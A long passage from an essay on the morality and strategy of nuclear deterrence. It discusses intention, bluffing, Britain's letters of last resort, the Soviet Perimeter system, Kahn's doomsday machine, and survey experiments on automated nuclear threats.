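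The claim that deterrence requires an intention to use the weapons rests mainly on the people below the president. Grisez allowed that Reagan might secretly have decided never to fire, but argued that the public policy would still be a commitment to kill millions, shared by those who sustained it. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the 1987 book makes a similar point about submarine crews, who cannot be bluffing whatever their leaders privately think. Kenny was willing to replace "intention" with "willingness", since leaders might only be keeping an option open. He thought this did not improve the moral case, because no one may keep open an option that is absolutely wrong.

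Grisez also thought that double effect could not justify the threat, even if every warhead were aimed at a military target. He reasoned that the threatened civilian deaths are part of what deters, so whoever relies on the threat has chosen them as a means. On this view, the test of the empty city can give different answers for the strike and for the threat. A warhead would still destroy a bunker in an evacuated Moscow, but the prospect would probably frighten Soviet leaders less. If fear of losing their army and their hold on power would still be enough to deter them, as Lewis would expect, then deterrence does not need the civilian deaths and Grisez's claim is doubtful.

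Grisez's criticism of anyone who would tolerate the deterrent until disarmament seems stronger. In traditional moral theology, to tolerate an evil is to permit someone else's wrongdoing, but a government that condemns its own intention and keeps it for now is still choosing it. In the lecture *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he concluded that everyone who shared the intention should repent and help dismantle the deterrent immediately.

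He did not claim that this would be safe, and he expected the Soviet Union to reduce the Western nations to puppets. The New York Review describes a similar forecast in the 1987 book, that at best the West would have to defer to Moscow as Finland did, and at worst it would share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. The reviewer thought this overstated, since a government that could hardly cope with Poland would not want to run Western Europe. These forecasts were never tested, because the Western deterrents were still in place when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

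The theologian James Turner Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found the book's argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. He objected that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez started by merging a rule of war, which developed historically and for prudential reasons, with the absolute commandment against slaying the innocent.

### Risk instead of intention

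McMahan accepts that any real deterrent needs people who intend to fire, because officers must be ready to obey and politicians in a democracy could hardly campaign on a promise to bluff. But he denies that this intention is what makes deterrence wrong.

McMahan first asks whether the ban on intending to retaliate is absolute. If it isn't, consequences can outweigh it, and a defender of deterrence can argue that keeping the peace justifies the intention. If it is, then running a deterrent that never fails is as wrong as burning cities. McMahan finds this absurd and doubts that even supporters of the ban believe it. The American bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance, which they would never have given to the nuclear destruction of cities. Barrie Paskins, another opponent of deterrence, compared the West to a man whose mistress would kill herself if he ended their affair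 abruptly. The affair is wrong, but he should withdraw from it gradually. McMahan replies that nobody would recommend withdrawing gradually from genocide.

An absolutist can answer that two forbidden acts need not be equally bad. Dworkin says that firing a revolver at a baby is wrong whether it holds six bullets or five, though anyone forced to choose should choose five. But this answer does not explain why the bishops allowed deterrence to continue at all, which is the part of McMahan's objection that applies to them.

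McMahan then describes two countries facing the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia, who have heard the argument from intention, deliberately leave the matter undecided, but they might well fire under the pressure of an attack. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia as a result. Suppose that Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 5 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. The argument from intention condemns only Sinceria, even though Incertia has a 2.5 percent chance of committing the massacre and Sinceria has a 1 percent chance.

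Kenny can partly answer this, because he also condemns being willing to retaliate, and leaders who keep the option open are willing. McMahan's other example is harder for him to answer. A leader who alone can release the weapons knows he would never do so, but he lets his officers believe the threat is real, which makes an attack very unlikely. The officers have the conditional intention, so the strict argument condemns the policy even though there is no chance that anyone will fire. McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to follow this policy. Dworkin replies that the officers intend only to obey orders. That seems unlikely to satisfy Kenny, who considered it horrible that a good serviceman should have to be willing to carry out a massacre on command.

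McMahan replaces the claim about intention with the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing something wrong or to support a policy that risks others doing it in one's name. This principle condemns deterrence as real democracies practise it, and it applies equally to Sinceria and Incertia. But the ban is not absolute and might be overridden if disarmament would have much worse consequences, so someone who opposes deterrence on McMahan's grounds has to estimate dangers that Grisez could ignore.

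### Whether the threat licenses the act

Kenny argues that because a massacre is wrong, intending one is wrong too. Dworkin instead starts with the threat. He thinks that some threats are legitimate because the people threatened can avoid the harm by not doing something they have no right to do. In his view, anyone entitled to make such a threat needs no further moral justification for carrying it out. For example, a government may not simply take money from a drunk driver who has hurt nobody, but it may do so if it has announced beforehand that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents.

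Dworkin therefore denies the general rule that it is wrong to intend an act that would be wrong if nobody had made a threat. He still agrees with Kenny about cities, because nobody is entitled to threaten civilians, who are not attacking anyone and cannot call off their government's attack. He holds that bombing them is impermissible because threatening them is, "and not the other way round".

This order of explanation is hard to accept for a massacre, which would be just as wrong without warning. Dworkin also derives the limits on threats from what a victim may do while stopping an attack, which seems to make the ethics of acts basic. His view is more useful for threats against the leaders who order an attack. Retaliation against them alone might be permissible on his account, but the defender might still gain nothing by it, and Dworkin adds that being entitled to do something does not by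 itself give anyone a reason to do it.

### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a community may override the ban on killing the innocent in a supreme emergency, when a regime such as Nazi Germany threatens to destroy it and everything it stands for. His main example was Britain's early bombing of German cities. He extended the idea to deterrence, writing that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan calls this reasoning absurd if it means that the threat stops the threatener from using nuclear weapons, since a country without them could not use them. It makes better sense as a claim about preventing a war or a conquest.

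Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reply that Walzer's exception rests on consequences, and that judging acts by their consequences is incoherent as a general theory of ethics. This seems too quick, because someone can hold that the ban applies regardless of consequences unless catastrophe threatens. Walzer also holds that the bomber crews must bear guilt for the killing even though they did what their office required. The New York Review's reviewer considers it intellectual suicide to call an act both wrong and necessary, but many people would describe a terrible choice that way.

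Nuclear deterrence fits Walzer's exception badly for other reasons. An emergency that lasts for forty years is hard to treat as an exception. An appeal to emergency can also justify, at most, acts that might avert the disaster. The threat might avert it, but retaliating after the cities have been destroyed would not, unless it stopped further attacks. So even someone who accepts Walzer's argument for threatening has little reason to accept carrying out the threat once it has failed.

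### Later papal teaching

John Paul II had tied his acceptance of deterrence to "current conditions", and those conditions changed. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops marked the letter's tenth anniversary with *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (1993), a statement on peacemaking after the Cold War. Pope Francis went further in November 2017, when he told a Vatican conference on disarmament that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession", deserved firm condemnation. At Hiroshima in November 2019 he called possessing them immoral.

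This closes the gap that critics had found in the 1983 letter between keeping weapons, which it allowed, and using them in ways that it forbade. Besides the argument from intention, Francis cited in 2017 the danger that weapons might go off by mistake. That danger would count against a deterrent even if everyone in charge of it were bluffing, and it is closer to McMahan's concern with risk than to Grisez's concern with the will.

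Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has continued in this direction. In August 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he spoke of the "illusory security" based on threats of mutual destruction. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he described nuclear deterrence as part of an irrational relationship between nations, based on fear instead of law and trust.

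Church leaders have continued to recommend gradual disarmament in practice. In February 2026, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire, Leo appealed to governments not to let it lapse without a successor. Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the American bishops' conference, urged policymakers to negotiate to keep its limits. Such a treaty leaves each side with well over a thousand deployed warheads, but supporting it is compatible with condemning possession if limits are a step toward abolition. The bishops justified their conditional acceptance of deterrence in 1983 in the same way, though Grisez would have asked what the crews operating the weapons were to intend in the meantime.

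## Britain's letters of last resort and the possibility of bluff

Britain's missile submarines carry orders, unread by their crews, for what to do after a nuclear attack. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand four times, once for the commander of each submarine. A commander would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy these "letters of last resort" unopened. The current letters are presumably by Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *British PM Burnham would call out Trump if in Britain's interest*.

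Britain's letters of last resort are very well suited to a bluff. Kavka's nation N needed a real intention to retaliate because it feared that a leak or a spy would expose a false one. A British prime minister can publicly promise retaliation and secretly order the commanders not to fire. If the promise deters an attack, the country gets the benefit of the threat without its leader intending a massacre.

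### Official statements and journalists' accounts

The Ministry of Defence has confirmed little beyond the existence of the letters. In *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019), a reply to a member of the public, it acknowledged having information on how new letters reach a submarine already at sea. It withheld the information because potential adversaries would be interested in how orders travel to the submarines.

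*Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) describes a later request for documents showing which options a prime minister has. The ministry answered on 16 July 2026 that it held none and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. It added that neither department had kept any previous prime minister's letters, so there would be none to release to historians.

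A Cabinet Office brief of June 1983 gives more detail about the procedure on the Polaris submarines then in service. The commander was to open a letter from the head of the fleet if there had clearly been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter.

The options are known only from journalists and former officials. UK Defence Journal takes its list from *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary in which the historian Peter Hennessy interviewed people who had run the deterrent. The table shows what each order would mean for the decision to fire.

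| Reported order | Who decides whether to fire | What the prime minister has resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | The prime minister, in advance | To retaliate |
| Do not retaliate | The prime minister, in advance | Not to retaliate |
| Use your own judgement | The submarine's commander | To leave the choice open |
| Join an ally's command | The ally's government | To leave the choice to the ally |

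Accounts differ about which ally. The documentary mentioned Australia and the United States, while Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian account of Burnham's first tasks, mentions the United States and Canada. The last option would be a large concession. In *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning* (2026), which is mainly about the weapons' cost, Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, stresses that Britain depends on American missile technology but that only its own politicians and naval officers control the weapons' use.

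Il Post also reports that the chief of the defence staff and other officers bring the prime minister several drafts of the letter, which she may use or ignore, and a shredder for everything she rejects. This account would be consistent with the ministry's claim to have no record of the options if the only copies are shredded or the Cabinet Office keeps them. David Cameron recalled in 2025 that he had asked John Major, an earlier prime minister, how Major had approached the task.

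Before opening the letter, a commander would have to establish that both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to take nuclear decisions were dead. He would try to do this without transmitting, since a signal could give away the submarine's position. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes attempts to pick up signals from several levels of naval and defence command, then a search for new editions of the *Today* programme on BBC Radio 4, and a wait rumoured to last a few days. The BBC ended Radio 4's long-wave broadcasts in June 2026. According to Il Post, the navy has dropped the radio check and relies on newer systems, including satellite signals.

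### What politicians have said they would do

Denis Healey, defence secretary in the late 1960s, was one of the prime minister's deputies for retaliation. Harrowell, in a blog post about Hennessy's documentary, recounts that Healey repeatedly pretended in exercises to authorise the launch of Britain's nuclear bombers, although he had decided not to do it in a real war. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that he would certainly have given his part of the order, but that he could never have forgiven himself afterwards.

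Both men spoke about this after leaving office, but Jeremy Corbyn did so while hoping to become prime minister. In September 2015, soon after becoming Labour leader, he told the BBC that he would never use nuclear weapons. General Nicholas Houghton, then chief of the defence staff, said on television that it would worry him if someone with that view came to power, because deterrence depended on the threat to use the weapons being credible.

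Later prime ministers have avoided Corbyn's answer. Theresa May told the House of Commons in July 2016 that she would be prepared to authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. Liz Truss said during her 2022 Conservative leadership campaign that she was ready to give the order. Keir Starmer was less direct as opposition leader. *Sir Keir Starmer admits he would push nuclear button as prime minister* (Menendez, 2024) reports that, when asked whether he would fire even if it might kill millions, he replied that deterrence works only if there is "a preparedness to use it" and called this a clear answer. Burnham has said that he will keep the deterrent, which leaves open whether he would use it.

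Like McNamara's public assurances, a yes from any of these politicians gives an adversary very little information. A no is much better evidence, since nobody who wanted to deter an attack would have a reason to say it, and this gives the complaint against Corbyn its force. Still, a leader who had refused might change his mind after an attack, or an officer might fire without permission. On the figures in the two-move game, the attacker should hold back unless it is about 91 percent sure that there will be no retaliation. A sincere refusal could give it that much confidence only if it were public.

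### When a bluff is the better policy

An enemy never sees the letter, so it can respond only to its guess about what the prime minister wrote. Suppose an attacker thinks the four reported orders are equally likely, and that a commander or an ally left to choose would be as likely to fire as not. It should then put the chance of a decision to fire at 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, or one half. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that the submarine will survive and its missiles will work, it should put the chance of retaliation at one quarter, still well above the 1/11 (about 9 percent) needed to deter it.

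Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent whatever the prime minister secretly orders. The defender loses 100 if it is attacked, or 160 in total if it also retaliates, so the expected loss is 1.6 with a real order to retaliate and 1 with a bluff. If the adversary can partly see through the bluff, an attack becomes more likely, but bluffing remains better until the chance of an attack reaches 1.6 percent. A prime minister who cares about foreign civilians as much as this defender does would have reason to order retaliation only if the bluff seemed quite easy to see through.

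In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis argued that bluffing cannot solve the paradox because the paradoxical case is by definition one in which pretending will not work, so anyone who recommends pretending is talking about a different case. He was right, but Britain may be in that different case. If its threat deters just as well when the secret order is not to retaliate, Britain does not need the intention that Kavka thought N had to form.

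Kavka's suggestion that a leader could bluff while trying to acquire the real intention makes sense only when the bluff is a weaker deterrent. If a bluff leaves a 2 percent chance of attack and a real intention leaves 1 percent, the expected losses are 2 and 1.6. Trying to acquire the intention, with a one in ten chance of success, would lower the bluffer's expected loss from 2 to 1.96. But if the sealed letters hide a bluff so well that the chance of attack is 1 percent either way, a prime minister who succeeded would corrupt herself without making an attack less likely, and would raise the expected loss from 1 to 1.6.

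### Leaks and mistakes

Kavka listed three things that could give a bluff away. The defender might be a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or the adversary might be shrewd and know the defender well. The letters largely remove the problem of collective decision, because one person writes them and nobody else needs to know the contents. They do nothing about a prime minister's character, which an adversary can study in decades of speeches and votes. (An agent whose reasoning others could inspect directly could not bluff at all.)

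Espionage may be less damaging than it seems. Suppose an adversary thinks the prime minister is equally likely to have ordered retaliation or restraint, and then a spy who is right 80 percent of the time reports that she ordered restraint. There is still a 20 percent chance that she ordered retaliation. The spy would have to be right more than ten times in eleven to bring that chance below the threshold of one in eleven. The adversary would also have to consider that British intelligence might have planted the report.

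*An Epitaph for the Cold War* says that everyone who understands the matter agrees that nuclear deterrence "cannot long last as mere bluff", and gives this as a reason why deterrence needs nuclear war to be a real option. Over several decades, someone may well reveal a bluff. But each British prime minister writes new letters, and the old ones no longer exist. An adversary who learned that one prime minister had been bluffing would not know what her successor had written, and could not look for a pattern in past letters.

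A bluff confined to the letter has another weakness. The letter matters only if the prime minister and her deputy are dead. If an adversary suspected that she would retaliate while alive but had ordered restraint after her death, it would have a reason to kill her first. To bluff consistently, she would have to decide not to retaliate in either case, and hide both decisions equally well.

A bluff can also end with Britain firing its missiles. The letter is useful only if the commander can fire without hearing from London, which means he could also fire against its instructions. If there is a one in five chance that he would, the expected loss after an attack rises from 100 to 112, and bluffing is better than a real order only if it raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to less than about 1.43 percent. While the prime minister is alive, a deputy or senior officer who believes her public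 threats might act on them in a crisis.

But the risk of a mistake also counts against a real order to retaliate. A crew might wrongly conclude from a failure of communications that Britain had been destroyed. A letter ordering retaliation could then start the nuclear war it was meant to deter, while a letter ordering the crew to hold fire would do no harm. Which danger is greater depends on whether a crew is more likely to make that mistake or to disobey the letter, and outsiders know very little about either.

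### The people who are not bluffing

In the 1960s some Christian writers hoped that Western governments might already be bluffing. The British defence minister Peter Thorneycroft said in February 1964 that the country's only defence was its ability to strike back with "some indestructible form of retaliation". *The Council and the Bomb* quotes him and complains that just-war thinkers who wanted to support the deterrent were explaining away such statements as simple bluff or clever equivocation.

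Paul Ramsey, an American Methodist who taught at Princeton, was the most prominent theologian to propose a bluff. He believed that deliberately attacking civilians was always wrong, but he wanted a form of deterrence that a Christian could support. He argued that an enemy would fear the civilian deaths that even strikes on military targets would cause, and would know that the same weapons could destroy cities, whatever their owners intended. If this was not enough to deter the enemy, he suggested, a government could appear willing to attack cities while having resolved not to.

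Ramsey later withdrew the suggestion for two reasons. He expected the enemy to discover what the leaders really intended. He also objected that, even if the leaders were innocent, thousands of their subordinates in silos, aircraft and submarines would have to be willing to commit murder, and he thought it wrong to tempt or enlist others to do what one would not do oneself.

His first reason is weaker in Britain, where one person can keep the secret alone, but his second applies in full. A submarine commander does not know whether his letter orders him to fire, so he has to be ready to obey if it does. Kenny objected that, whatever its leaders intend, a country has the power to destroy an enemy's population only because individuals in its forces are willing to use it. All the servicemen he had spoken to hoped profoundly that the order would never come, but hoping not to receive an order is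 different from being unwilling to obey it.

McMahan's example of a leader who secretly knows he will never release the weapons was meant to show that subordinates' willingness to launch them can be harmless. The letters only partly fit this example, because McMahan's leader has sole control of the weapons, while a British prime minister relies on the commander to obey her. She also cannot bind her successor. Officers trained to carry out any letter will carry out her successor's, and she cannot know what it will contain.

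A bluff cannot be everyone's private policy, either. Suppose retaliation needs four people to cooperate, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of having secretly decided to refuse. The chance that all four will cooperate is 1/16, about 6 percent, which is too low to deter the attacker in the game even if the weapons are certain to work. So a prime minister who bluffs relies on most of the people below her not bluffing. Replacing the crew with a machine that retaliates automatically would avoid corrupting them, but the machine would then have to carry out the threat.

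The same difficulty applies to the public. Grisez's argument in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence* implies that voters who support the deterrent because they want an attack avenged have a murderous will, even if the prime minister has ordered restraint. The argument applies less clearly to voters who want to keep the submarines but hope that she has ordered the commanders not to fire. Their position is roughly the bluffer's, since they support a threat that they hope is empty.

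Voters can also complain that a bluffing prime minister deceives them as well as the enemy. Kenny acknowledged that an insincere threat involves deception. Most people will think this a small wrong compared with planning a massacre, though that comparison won't satisfy anyone who thinks lying is always forbidden. The loss of accountability seems more serious, because officials destroy the letters when a prime minister leaves office, and voters therefore cannot judge her on what may be the gravest decision she ever makes. But the public already knows that she may have ordered restraint, and so does any adversary who reads the newspapers. *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, mentions that the letters may contain an order not to use the weapons.

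### Bluffing and not having decided

A leader who bluffs has secretly decided not to retaliate, but many leaders have probably never decided either way. Kenny wrote that if Britain's enemies do not know whether it would retaliate, "neither do we", and he included the prime minister in "we". He thought that even a president with detailed war plans does not know what orders he would give in an actual crisis.

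The two states of mind may look the same to an enemy. Kenny borrowed the term "existential deterrent" from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Bundy meant the fear that comes from the existence of weapons able to survive an attack. He thought this fear depended on uncertainty about what could happen and very little on declared policy. If he was right, a prime minister could deter an attack by keeping the submarines at sea and declining to discuss what she would do. She would not have to lie, and Starmer's word "preparedness" would be accurate if he had simply kept the option open.

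But being undecided carries a risk that a successful bluff avoids. If an undecided leader has an even chance of retaliating, the expected loss after an attack is 130, compared with 100 for a leader who is certain to hold back. Kenny's objection to keeping the option open applies to the undecided leader but not to the bluffer, who has firmly ruled out retaliation.

The letters make it harder for a prime minister to remain undecided, because she has to write something. The closest she can come to postponing the decision is to tell the commander to use his own judgement, but he may know only that Britain has gone silent. He would have even less of the information that Lewis thought a president would lack, and no government to consult. If she orders him to join an ally, a foreign leader would decide, and that leader may already have decided to retaliate. Of the reported orders, only the order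 not to retaliate rules out the massacre, provided that the commander obeys it.

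## The Soviet Perimeter system and the doomsday machine

A submarine commander who opens a letter ordering retaliation can still refuse to fire. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a device that would remove that choice. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a machine costing perhaps $10 billion and buried thousands of feet underground, whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode there. Kahn called this a doomsday machine, and the name now covers any device that retaliates without a human decision after the attack.

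John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a compendium of Kahn's writings, lists the six properties Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine would do very well on the first three. It would also be fairly cheap compared with the $27.3 billion over five years that McNamara recommended for strategic forces a few years later. Apart from the risk of coding errors, Kahn wrote, it seemed the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

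Kahn nevertheless rejected the doomsday machine because nobody could control it well enough. It gave deterrence the best chance of working, but a failure would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically". In the small game between attacker and defender, an ordinary deterrent that left a 1 percent chance of attack had an expected loss of 1.6 units. If human extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the machine is better only if the chance of its ever going off, for any reason, is below 0.016 percent, or about one in 6,000. If extinction counts as a greater loss, the chance must be lower still.

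Kahn also objected to a version in which political leaders, rather than a computer, controlled the trigger. He doubted any Western government would spend billions to give a few people such power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender.

Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts and program the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets committed any of them. The Soviets would then hurry to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side from having a machine. Such a precommitment helps a country only if its rival has not already made one.

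Kahn once worried that some colonel would read about the idea and write a formal requirement for it, but found that almost everyone thought it unacceptable. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure that neither superpower had built such a system or ever would. Kahn did see the problem the machine was meant to solve. In a passage that John Wohlstetter reprints, he predicted that a president whose anger had cooled would realise that nothing could undo the damage, and might prefer to make the best of a bad situation rather than take revenge.

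### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners had the more practical worry that an American strike might kill the leadership before it could order a reply. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that in the early years of the missile force, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the ordinary military communication system. A few warheads on Moscow might therefore have prevented a large and otherwise undamaged force from launching.

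Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was meant to prevent this. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with perfecting the system, which it calls "partially automatic", and dates its entry into combat duty to 1985. The sequence below mostly follows the description by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Delegating Destruction*:

1. Someone in authority switches the system on, presumably in a crisis.
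2. Sensors measuring radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too and transfers authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.
5. The officer decides whether to fire. In most accounts, he would do so by launching rockets that broadcast orders to the surviving missiles.

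HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, adds that the system would shut down if the link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, "likely" between 15 minutes and an hour. Surviving leaders could then give the order themselves. This detail is less certain than the general outline.

Much of the public account of Perimeter depends on a few people. The best-known version, a 2009 article in *Wired*, drew on an interview with Yarynich, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commenting on the article when it appeared, still called the system "alleged". Yarynich had worked on Perimeter, so he is a good witness to its existence and purpose, but outsiders have had little chance to check the details. It is also unclear what remains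 of the system, and Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

In all these accounts, a person in the bunker made the final decision, so Perimeter was not a true doomsday machine. It automated the judgement that the leaders were dead but left a junior officer to decide whether to retaliate. He would have had to decide after the threat had failed to deter an attack, knowing even less than the president in Lewis's argument, perhaps only that there had been explosions and that Moscow was silent. Soviet planners had found a way to protect the means of retaliation, but retaliation still depended on somebody being willing to use them.

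### Why keep it secret?

According to IEEE Spectrum, Perimeter had been an open secret since 1993, eight years after it came into service. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which parodied Kahn's idea, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviets have not yet announced it. Perimeter had the same weakness while it was secret. If an American planner believed that killing the Soviet leadership would reduce the chance of retaliation from 50 percent to 5 percent, he would favour attacking, because 5 percent is below the two-move game's threshold of 1/11. A system he had never heard of might have restored the chance to 50 percent, adding to the deaths after an attack without discouraging it.

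Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, offered an explanation for the secrecy. Both thought Perimeter was there to restrain Soviet leaders, according to the *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy his ability to retaliate has a reason to fire as soon as he gets a warning, even a doubtful one. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, and the "hotheads" around him would have a weaker case for firing at once. Only the Soviet leadership had to know about the system for it to serve this purpose.

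This explanation would account for the secrecy, but the evidence for it is what two men said years later. It also assumes that Soviet leaders wanted to retaliate. A leader who thought retaliation was useless would have no reason to launch on a doubtful warning just to avoid losing the chance to retaliate.

Soviet leaders had reason to distrust warnings. On 26 September 1983, the early-warning system falsely indicated that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Perimeter did not enter service until 1985, and a false warning alone would not have triggered it, because the system required evidence of an actual explosion. But an accidental explosion combined with a breakdown in communications could have met both its conditions, and then only the officer in the bunker could have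 prevented a war.

The main practical argument against removing that officer is the risk of false alarms. Suppose a fully automatic system halves the chance of attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but has a chance *e* of firing by mistake, in which case the enemy replies in full and the total loss is again 160. The system's expected loss is 160 × (0.005 + *e*). This is lower than the human-controlled threat's 1.6 only if *e* is below 0.5 percent, and lower than the perfect bluff's 1 only if *e* is below 0.125 percent. Nobody could show by testing that a system would be this reliable in a nuclear war.

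### Moving the choice to the builder

With a doomsday machine that nobody can stop, no one ever has to decide whether to carry out a failed threat. The defender makes a single choice before any attack and can make it by comparing expected losses. It needs neither Gauthier's original argument that retaliating is rational nor Kavka's programme of self-corruption. (Kavka himself mentioned automatic devices among the agents to whom a defender might hand control.)

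However, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people have to design such a machine, switch it on and, if it has an override, refrain from using the override. With an override, someone would still have to choose whether to retaliate after an attack, so the paradox of rationality would remain. The builder can escape it completely only by leaving out the override, but Kahn found the machine intolerable precisely because it lacked one.

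The moral paradox is harder to escape, since the machine would kill the same people as a human commander. Someone who plants a time bomb is responsible for the deaths even if he is asleep when it explodes. Grisez and Kenny would say that the builder conditionally intends a massacre and has built a machine to carry it out. McMahan, who objects to the risk of wrongdoing, would have at least as much reason to object to the machine, because no officer could refuse to fire at the last moment. Automation spares the crews from doing wrong, but those who build the machine still do wrong, as does anyone who could dismantle it and leaves it running.

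Some philosophers have argued in the other direction, from a right to build such a device to a right to carry out its threat by hand. Claire Finkelstein, a legal scholar, sets out two versions in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999). The first comes from Warren Quinn, who was writing about criminal punishment. We might expect a right to threaten punishment to depend on a right to punish, but Quinn reversed the order:

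1. People have a right to defend themselves against wrongful attack.
2. They therefore have a right to deter attackers by threatening to punish them.
3. If they may make this threat, they may program a device to carry it out automatically.
4. If the device may inflict the punishment, they may inflict it themselves.

The device helps Quinn's argument because setting one up looks like ordinary self-protection. A householder who puts spikes on a wall does nothing further when a burglar climbs onto them. Finkelstein objects to extending the argument from devices to people. Someone who installs a device makes one decision, which covers both the threat and the harm, and can justify it by the attacks it will prevent. Someone who punishes by hand makes a second decision after the attack, when there is nothing left to prevent. Quinn's example leaves out this second decision, which is the one that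 needs justifying.

She also thinks that Quinn's argument allows punishments that are too severe. A woman may kill a man to stop him from raping her, so if the right to punish extended as far as the right to self-defence, it would permit death as a punishment for rape, which Finkelstein considers excessive.

Larry Alexander had reasoned similarly from device to person in "The Doomsday Machine: Proportionality, Punishment and Prevention" (1980). He proposed that a threat is legitimate if only two conditions are met, that the act it is meant to prevent is wrongful and that the potential wrongdoer has notice of what will happen. The harm need not be proportionate to the offence. Alexander saw that this would allow a town to install a machine gun that automatically fires at trespassers on the courthouse lawn, as long as the town publicises it well enough. According to Finkelstein, he accepted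 this result.

Alexander's position has some appeal, since anyone who has read the warning can avoid being shot by keeping off the grass. But some people will miss the sign or forget it, and most of us would think it monstrous for a guard to shoot them. If a person may do whatever a machine may do, then it is also wrong for the machine to shoot them if it is wrong for the guard. The example therefore counts at least as strongly against the machine gun as in favour of the guard.

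Neither argument would justify destroying cities because, as Dworkin argues, the residents cannot call off their government's attack. Perimeter failed even Alexander's undemanding second condition, because the American leaders it targeted had not been warned about it.

### Testing whether automation adds credibility

No government is known to have used a fully automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied such threats with survey experiments. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop*, gives the fullest results.

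In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the human-controlled version of this threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch the weapon if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

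The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about 400 for each type of nuclear threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group). But they put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher.

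A second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used 117 members of Parliament. Each read both nuclear threats, in random order, after the vague warning.

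| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the human-controlled one, and the small difference in accident risk was not significant either. Yet automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear use differed by only about half a point, too little to explain the drop. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain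 to voters. The sample is small and the effect on the seven-point scale was only 0.18, so the result needs to be replicated.

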